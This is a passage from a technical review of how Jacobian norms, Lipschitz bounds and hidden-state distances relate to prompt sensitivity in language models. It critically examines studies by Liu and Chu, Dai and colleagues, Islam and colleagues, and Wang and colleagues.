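The lowest norms thus went with the smallest variation in scores, but the two measure different kinds of stability. The Jacobian describes how the output for one question responds to a small change in its embeddings. The standard deviations describe how much the score on a whole task varies with the choice of solved examples. The student has no examples in its prompt, so its standard deviations measure how much the result of training depends on the teacher's examples. The standard deviations don't measure the effect of rewording a question, and low Jacobian norms with respect to the question don't imply that different training examples will produce similar adapters.

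Prompt length complicates the comparison with in-context learning. Jukić and Šnajder report that answering with 16 examples took Llama 3 8B about 120 times as long as answering the question alone, so the prompts must differ greatly in length. If each example is as long as the question, the prompt is 17 times as long. Length alone could then make the norm √17 ≈ 4.1 times as large if each token kept its influence, or reduce the norm if that influence shrank enough. Calculating the norm from only the Jacobian columns for the question would make the comparison fair. The comparison with pattern-based fine-tuning is more informative because that method also adapts the weights and doesn't need 16 examples in the prompt.

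Rescaling the norms to a range of 0 to 1 hides how large the difference is. Suppose the student's typical rescaled value is 0.2 and another method's is 0.4. If the original norms ran from 0 to 100, the typical norms are 20 and 40, and the student is half as sensitive. If they ran from 100 to 110, the typical norms are 102 and 104, a difference of about 2%. Without the original values, readers also can't calculate a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant or say how far an embedding must move before an answer changes.

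The histogram mostly shows typical norms, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the largest, and a few inputs with very large Jacobian norms would barely change the histogram's shape. In the JACHESS paper, Jukić and Šnajder use "penultimate layer" to mean the logits. If it means the last hidden state here, an adapter could lower the norm by shrinking the hidden states without making any answer more stable.

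The WILDA paper also reports a correlation of −0.968, which is between the distance from test questions to training questions and how often wrong answers were corrected, not between the norm and stability. For each test question, the researchers measured how far its final hidden state lay from the nearest training question that the teacher had labelled correctly, and sorted the test questions into ten groups by this distance. Corrections became rarer as the distance grew. On data from other tasks, the correlation was −0.916.

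This result fits the idea that correct answers spread to similar questions, and is better evidence for it than the histogram. But the calculation doesn't use a Jacobian. Some questions may also be easy to correct simply because they are of a common type and so are close to many training questions.

A closer test of the norm would compare students that differ in stability but were trained in nearly the same way. The paper has three suitable versions on RTE, where the standard deviation was 0.3 when the teacher's examples stayed fixed during training, 0.6 when their order changed, and 3.0 when the teacher received new examples in each round. If the norm tracks this kind of stability, the third version should have visibly higher norms than the other two. If all three have similar norms, the low norms probably come from training on the teacher's probabilities, and the differences in standard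 deviation have another cause.

### Limiting the weights instead of the Jacobian

*Scaling Makes It Possible* also aims for a lower Lipschitz constant during fine-tuning, but through the weight matrices. It studies "impossible" languages, which are versions of English that break the patterns of human language, for example by reversing every sentence or moving a verb's ending four words to the right.

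The paper's training method, the Lipschitz-Optimizer, adds several operations to each ordinary update of the weights. It first shrinks all weights slightly, in proportion to their size. It then computes the singular values of each matrix and lowers any above a threshold to that threshold. Finally, it moves the weights back towards their values before fine-tuning and caps the singular values again. The shrinking step comes from a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weights, which, unlike the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, can be computed without input text.

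The theoretical case starts from the fact that if the original model has Lipschitz constant L₀, and the difference between the fine-tuned and original models has constant L₁, then the fine-tuned model's constant is at most L₀ + L₁. If L₁ is small, fine-tuning can't raise the constant by much. However, L₀ is unknown and may be enormous, and cutting singular values limits only the product of the layers' bounds, which can be many orders of magnitude larger than the slopes at real inputs.

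The paper also claims that a lower constant improves performance, treating a sentence in an impossible language as an English sentence plus a perturbation. But a model that gave nearly the same output for both sentences would fail to predict the next word in one of them. After "The earth revolves around the", the model should predict "sun". In fully reversed English, it should predict "earth" after "sun the around revolves".

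The measured results are modest but consistent. They are perplexities, where a perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens:

| Language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lipschitz-Optimizer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 9.38 | 9.02 | −3.8% |
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 7.37 | 6.97 | −5.4% |
| Sentences partly reversed | 5.47 | 5.11 | −6.6% |
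| Sentences fully reversed | 5.07 | 4.81 | −5.1% |
| Verb marker moved four tokens | 5.35 | 5.02 | −6.2% |
| Verb marker moved four words | 6.11 | 5.73 | −6.2% |

Training also reached in 200 steps what ordinary fine-tuning reached in 500. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting singular values, because the method also restrains the weights in two other ways. The results table also includes no run of the Lipschitz-Optimizer on the unaltered control texts, so the improvement may be unrelated to perturbed language.

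Elsewhere, the same paper lists a perplexity of 4.18 for Llama 3.2 3B on fully reversed sentences after ordinary fine-tuning, which is better than the 4.81 with the Lipschitz-Optimizer, apparently for the same model. The two sets of runs presumably differ in length or settings. If so, the gains in the table could reflect faster progress early in training rather than a better final model.

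## Whether the norm predicts what happens when a prompt is changed

Training with a Jacobian penalty made some models less sensitive to missing words, but that result compares training methods rather than prompts. To test whether a model is more likely to change its answer to a reworded prompt when the Jacobian norm at the original prompt is high, one would measure the norm at many prompts, reword each one, and compare the norms with the changes in the output. Nobody appears to have done this with the Frobenius norm of a large language model's full Jacobian, but several studies have measured related quantities.

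### From small movements to real edits

A Jacobian describes how the output responds to arbitrarily small changes in the input, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces one token with another, which moves the input by the distance between their embeddings.

Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and those of unrelated tokens are perpendicular, so that two unrelated tokens are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Replacing one token with an unrelated one moves the input by 1.41, and replacing nine tokens this way moves it by √9 × √2 ≈ 4.24. Synonyms may be closer together, but a paraphrase usually changes several words at once. Even if the slope at the original prompt predicts the effect of each substitution well, it may not predict their combined effect.

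Inserting a word causes a different problem. A prompt of 100 tokens becomes one of 101, so the two inputs have different numbers of dimensions and the distance between them is undefined. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pad every prompt to a fixed length with a special embedding. But if the new word comes first, every later token shifts by one place and is compared with a different token. In the example, the distance is then about √101 × 1.41 = 14.2, the same as for a completely different text. Adding the same word at the end changes only one position, for a distance of 1.41. A Lipschitz bound therefore allows ten times as much change for the first edit as for the second, although both may be equally harmless.

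Counting edits avoids this problem. A Lipschitz constant based on the Levenshtein distance described in the first section limits how much the output can change per edited character. For example, if the top logit has a margin of 2 over the next highest, and no single edit can narrow its gap to any other logit by more than 0.5, then no three edits can change the top token.

For a short prompt, trying every edit can certify the smallest distance. A prompt of 100 characters, with an alphabet of 95 printable characters, has about 19,000 neighbours at distance 1, and a model can process all of them. At distance 2 there are roughly 180 million. Larger distances require a bound based on the model's structure, which for a transformer would probably be as loose as the layer products described earlier.

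Levenshtein distance also ignores meaning. Changing "The box is not big" to "The box is not large" takes four edits, and so does changing it to "The box is big". A certificate that covers the first, harmless change also covers the second, so the model would have to treat opposite statements alike.

### A bound based on hidden states

Liu and Chu avoid the problem of matching up tokens by comparing one hidden-state vector per prompt at each layer. Their bound, introduced in the first section, is

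|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient at the first prompt‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where Δh is the difference between the two prompts' hidden states. The log probability is that of a single token, normally the correct answer. The gradient is therefore a Jacobian with one row, and its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal.

Liu and Chu's study, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, covers 11 small models: three each from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 families and two from Llama 3.2. The largest has 4 billion parameters. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into 12 templates. One template contains only the question, the options and the word "Answer:", while others begin with phrases such as "Could you provide a response to the following question". They also used 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

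In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient norm was highest in the early layers, while the distance between the hidden states grew from near 0 to about 70. Their product rose across the layers in every model and dataset. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes the bound too high to guarantee that the output won't change. They contrast this with the image classifier ResNet-101, which pulled images of the same class together in the first three of its four stages.

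Liu and Chu measured distance differently for the image classifier and the language models. They rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They left the language models' vectors at their original lengths, which is why a distance of 70 was possible. These vectors can grow longer with depth because of the residual connections, and longer vectors can be farther apart even when their directions are more alike. For example, two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart, while two vectors of length 100 at an angle of 30 degrees are 52 apart. The growth in distance may therefore partly reflect longer vectors.

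Changing the length of the hidden states doesn't affect the product, because the gradient shrinks as the vectors grow. But a product that rises across layers can't explain prompt sensitivity either. Every layer's bound applies to the same change in the output, so if they are all valid, the smallest one sets the limit, even when later layers have higher bounds.

### Making the hidden states equal

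Liu and Chu tested the role of the distance by removing it. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from a second prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. They then compared the output with the second prompt's ordinary output. The results for Qwen1.5 4B on a set of school science questions were:

| Where the hidden states were made equal | Average change in log probability | Reduction |
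|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 71% |

A change of 2.49 in the log probability multiplies or divides the probability by 12. Making the hidden states equal reduced the change in all 11 models and four datasets, and more so in later layers. Liu and Chu take this to confirm that the distance causes prompt sensitivity.

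The result is weaker evidence for the first-order bound than it seems. The last position's final hidden state fully determines the next token's probabilities, so replacing it after the last layer would remove the whole difference between the outputs in any model. Replacing the hidden state at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which a difference can reappear, so later replacements should reduce the difference more whether or not the bound is accurate.

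The remaining change of 0.73 also shows that the bound is incomplete. When the distance is zero, the bound is zero, so the outputs should be identical. They can differ only if the later layers use information that the replacement didn't cover, presumably the hidden states at other token positions. Four of the 12 templates end in "Answer:", so their last tokens have the same embedding. A bound that used only the last position would be zero at the embedding layer for any pair of these templates, although their outputs differ.

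### Whether the first-order bound holds

The bound uses the slope at one prompt to limit the change over the whole distance to another. At the output layer, a token's log probability is a concave function of the last hidden state, so its graph never rises above any of its tangents. The bound therefore holds for every increase in log probability, however far the hidden state moves, but it can fail for a decrease.

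For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose output embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the correct token has a probability of 99%, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the hidden state has a norm of 0.014. Moving the hidden state by 6.5 in the worst direction lowers the probability to 1%, so the log-probability falls by 4.6. The bound based on the original gradient is only 0.014 × 6.5 = 0.09. At the shifted hidden state, the gradient norm is 1.40 and the bound is 9.1, which covers the change. A gradient measured where the model is confidently right is therefore a poor guide to how much a rewording could reduce its confidence.

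The bound can also be far too high, because it assumes that the rewording moves the hidden state in the steepest direction. Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states have 3,072 dimensions, and a random movement in that many dimensions typically changes the output by about 1/√3,072, or 1.8%, as much as a movement of the same size along the gradient. Rewordings don't move the hidden state randomly, but there is no particular reason to expect them to move it along the gradient.

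In an appendix to the study, Liu and Chu repeated their calculations for other target tokens, including random digits. They used the same pairs of prompts, so the distances stayed the same and only the gradients could make the bounds differ. Digits had a larger gradient norm than answer letters, and therefore a higher bound, but their log probability changed much less.

The measured changes partly reflect where the model is likely to put its answer, as well as which answer it favors. Several templates stop right after the last answer option, where a model may continue with a line break or other text before it gives a letter. The correct letter's probability can then be low even if the model would go on to choose it, which can distort comparisons with a template that ends in "Answer:".

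Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. A question's score is the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. If 9 of 12 templates lead to the correct answer, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the score is 0.41. The highest possible score with 12 templates is 0.55. A switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score.

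Within each model family, models with a higher average bound across the layers had a higher PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and each family has only two or three models. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the bound accounts for the correlation. If the distance alone correlated with the score just as well, the gradient norm would add nothing to the prediction.

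### Which edits move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu ranked seven kinds of edit by how far they moved the hidden state:

| Kind of edit | What changed |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the first half | one word of the template, such as "helpful" to "useful" |
| Synonym in the second half | one word of the template, such as "correct" to "suitable" |
| Slight misalignment | one word removed and another added later in the sentence |
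| Strong misalignment | the final instruction moved to the start |
| Typos | letters added, dropped, swapped or replaced in up to three words |
| Surface formatting | up to three changes to spaces, capitals or punctuation |
| Paraphrase | up to three words replaced by GPT-5.4 |

Typos usually moved the hidden state farthest, followed by formatting changes and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu explain that a typo often breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. Strong misalignment always moved the hidden state farther than slight misalignment did. The paper contradicts itself on whether misalignment or synonyms moved it farther. The main text says misalignment did, while the appendix says synonyms did in all cases.

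The effect of an edit's position depended on the model. In Pythia models, changing a word in the second half of the template had a larger effect than changing one in the first half. The two smaller Qwen1.5 models showed the same pattern, but in the 4-billion-parameter version, changes in the first half had the larger effect.

The gradient doesn't affect this ranking, because every comparison starts from the same prompt and so has the same gradient. The ranking also doesn't use the change in the answer. A typo may move the hidden state a long way in directions that hardly affect the next token, while replacing "correct" with "suitable" may move it less but in a direction that affects the next token more.

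### The gradient norm as a baseline

Measuring what happens to the answers after a perturbation is a more direct test. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, did this with a measure called FI, for first-order local influence, and used the Jacobian norm as a baseline. Both measures start from *f*, the negative log probability of the answer the model predicts. The baseline is the length of the gradient ∇f with respect to the chosen input numbers, so it again uses one row of a Jacobian. FI is

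∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f,

where *G* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in those inputs affects the probabilities of all the possible answers. FI is the largest possible ratio between the squared change in *f* and the squared change in the distribution of answers.

Dai and colleagues argue that the gradient norm, unlike FI, depends on arbitrary units. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient for a pixel becomes 255 times smaller, while FI stays the same. They also point out that the gradient for the predicted answer ignores how close the other answers are.

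Because FI is independent of units, it can miss differences in how strongly input numbers affect the answers. Two input numbers that affect the answers in the same pattern have equal FI values, even if a small change to the first has a thousand times the effect of an equal change to the second. With only two possible answers, FI is (1 − p)/p for any single input number that has an effect, where *p* is the predicted answer's probability, so it can't distinguish between those input numbers at all.

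In the experiment on language models, Dai and colleagues used each measure to select the 0.1% most sensitive embedding dimensions. They then shifted these dimensions in the direction that most reduced the probability of the predicted answer. The table shows average accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question:

| Dimensions perturbed | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
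|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Randomly chosen | 28.8% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Highest gradient norm | 24.5% | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Highest FI | 24.0% | 60.8% | 73.7% |

The gradient norm was almost as good as FI at finding sensitive dimensions. In each model, perturbing the dimensions found with the gradient norm reduced accuracy about 90% as much as perturbing those found with FI, while perturbing random dimensions had hardly any effect.

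For very small steps, changing the dimensions with the largest gradients lowers the predicted answer's log probability at least as much as changing any other set of the same size. FI's small advantage may arise because the steps were too large for the gradient to stay constant, or because lowering the predicted answer's probability isn't quite the same as making a particular alternative more probable than it. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

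The gradient norm did much worse than FI on images in one of three models, Qwen-VL. Dai and colleagues masked the ten pixels with the highest value of each measure and tested the model on four kinds of questions. Average accuracy was 73% on the original images, 69% after masking the pixels with the highest gradient norms, and 45% after masking those with the highest FI. On two kinds of questions, masking the high-gradient pixels raised accuracy. Masking replaces a pixel whatever its current value, so the change can be large and may go in a direction that doesn't lower accuracy.

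The measures differed by only about 2 points in the two newer models. But the paper lists the same accuracies on the original images for both models in all four categories, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

In an example from the preprint of the same work, by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), Qwen-VL had to identify the decomposer in a diagram of an ocean food web. It gave the correct answer, the bat star, a probability of 72%. Masking only the ten patches with the highest FI reduced this to 43%, and the model chose kelp instead, although the masked patches weren't needed to answer the question.

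These experiments support using gradients to find weak points within one prompt or image. They don't show that gradients can predict which of two prompts, or which of two models, is more sensitive. The perturbations to the embeddings were deliberately harmful, whereas a user who rewords a question isn't trying to follow the gradient.

### Rounding errors at very small scales

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the program that runs a model doesn't behave like a smooth function at the very small scales where derivatives are defined. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B by measuring

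‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε,

where *v* is a direction of length 1, ε is the size of the step, and *f* gives the last hidden state. For a smooth function, this ratio approaches ‖Jv‖ as ε shrinks. If *v* is one of the Jacobian's singular directions, ‖Jv‖ is the corresponding singular value.

Islam and colleagues found three regimes:

| Size of the change | Effect on the last hidden state |
|---|---|
| Below a threshold that depends on the prompt | none, because rounding removes the change |
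| Slightly above the threshold | dominated by rounding errors, and similar in all directions |
| Much larger, for example 0.1 | larger in directions with larger singular values |

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the threshold averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ in Llama 3.1 8B with 32-bit numbers. It was similar in all 4,096 singular directions, although the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding removes much smaller changes to a number of that size. A change that isn't rounded away can spread through the layers.

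The measured slopes in the middle regime can be very large even though the hidden state barely moves. When Islam and colleagues moved the input in tiny steps, at least half the steps had no effect, but the average slope for Llama was in the millions. A jump of 0.0001 after a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a slope of 10 million. Over the whole series of steps, the hidden state moved by at most 0.0001 on one set of prompts and 0.015 on the other.

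Rounding keeps the running program's output constant between jumps, so its literal derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation instead applies the derivative formulas of the exact functions to the rounded values, so its result describes the trend across many jumps. The Jacobian is therefore meaningful only for changes well above the scale of rounding errors.

This matters most for estimates that use small differences instead of backpropagation. In the steepest direction, where the true singular value is 615, a single small step gave an estimate above 900. Averaging over 10 or more slightly shifted starting points brought it to about 600. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so the rounding effects begin at much larger changes.

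The Jacobian can overestimate the effect of large changes. Wang and colleagues report that the last hidden states in their experiments on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly had lengths of 140 to 150. Two vectors of length 150 can be at most 300 apart. If hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B are about this long, a slope of 615 can persist for a distance of at most 300/615, or about 0.49. For a longer movement in that direction, the Jacobian would predict an impossibly large change. The slope is therefore informative only between the scale of rounding errors and the scale at which the model's response levels off, and replacing a word may fall outside this range.

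The same data allow a rare estimate of the gap between the two Jacobian norms. The first, second and 50th singular values for the France prompt are 615, 387 and 31, which fit a decay of roughly 1/k^0.76. If the other values follow the same curve, the Frobenius norm is about 1.6 times the spectral norm. This estimate comes from only one prompt, but it falls within the plausible range given in an earlier section.

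Rounding errors can change the chosen token when the two highest logits are nearly equal. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tested a fine grid of inputs within 10⁻⁸ of it in each of two directions. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, even when one of the directions had a singular value near zero. In their ordinary prompts, the average margin was between 0.5 and 1, so rounding is unlikely to change any particular token. But a long answer contains many tokens, and rounding could change the answer if any one of them is close to a tie.

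### How a changed token affects the rest of an answer

A language model adds each token it chooses to its input before predicting the next one. The answers to the original and edited prompts stay identical until the edit changes one of these tokens. From then on, the inputs differ by a whole embedding at that position as well as by the edit itself. The added difference affects every later prediction, and the two answers may never return to the same wording.

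Even small chances of a change add up over a long answer. If an edit has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens is 63%. Many of these changes are harmless, for example when a model writes "so" instead of "therefore". Others alter the steps of a calculation. The Jacobian at the first token doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures neither the later margins nor what the model would write after a change.

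Wang and colleagues tried to bound how an edit's effect carries through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They represent the question by a vector *x* and the state of the reasoning after step *k* by a vector hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x). They assume that *f* is Lipschitz in both inputs:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖.

At each step, the difference inherited from the previous step is multiplied by at most γ, and the changed question adds at most C‖δ‖, where δ is the change in *x*. After *K* steps, the theorem limits the difference to

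(A·γᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖,

where *A* is the largest ratio of the difference after the first step to ‖δ‖. If γ is below 1, the limit approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ) as the number of steps grows. It never reaches zero, because the model uses the changed question again at every step.

The paper also concludes that more steps lower the bound, which doesn't follow from its definitions. The reasoning starts from the same state for both questions, so the difference after the first step is at most C‖δ‖, and *A* is at most *C*. The bound therefore rises with every step, or stays the same if γ is zero. For example, with A = C = 1, γ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 1, the bound is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, approaching 2.

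The central assumption doesn't hold for ordinary generated text, because each step picks tokens, and that choice has no finite Lipschitz constant. The assumption would suit a model that passed its hidden states from step to step without turning them into tokens.

Wang and colleagues checked that γ is below 1 by treating the bound as an equality and fitting it to measured differences. For Qwen3 8B, the fitted values were 0.754 on competition mathematics and 0.015 on graduate-level science questions. A Lipschitz constant must hold for every input, so it can't differ between sets of questions. The fitted values describe typical behaviour, and a few inputs could exceed them.

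To measure prompt sensitivity, Wang and colleagues asked a model each question using 11 to 29 different prompts and calculated the entropy of the answers, scaled from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when all differ. On the mathematics questions, the average entropy was 0.475 for Llama 2 7B, 0.366 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.097 for Qwen3 8B. The more accurate models were also more consistent.

Across all models and datasets, the spread of the prompts' embeddings correlated at 0.62 with the disagreement among answers. This supports the intuition that larger changes to the input have larger effects. But the correlation combines data from four models whose embeddings and reliability differ, so differences between models may account for part of it. The study measured no Jacobians, so it can't show whether a norm would improve on embedding distance alone as a predictor of disagreement.

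Disagreement usually fell as the reasoning got longer. But questions that took only one step also had consistent answers, probably because they were easy. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to use a set number of steps from 1 to 16, disagreement fell at first and then levelled off. The levelling off fits the theorem's prediction that some sensitivity remains however long the reasoning is. The theorem doesn't explain the earlier fall, because its bound never decreases as steps are added.
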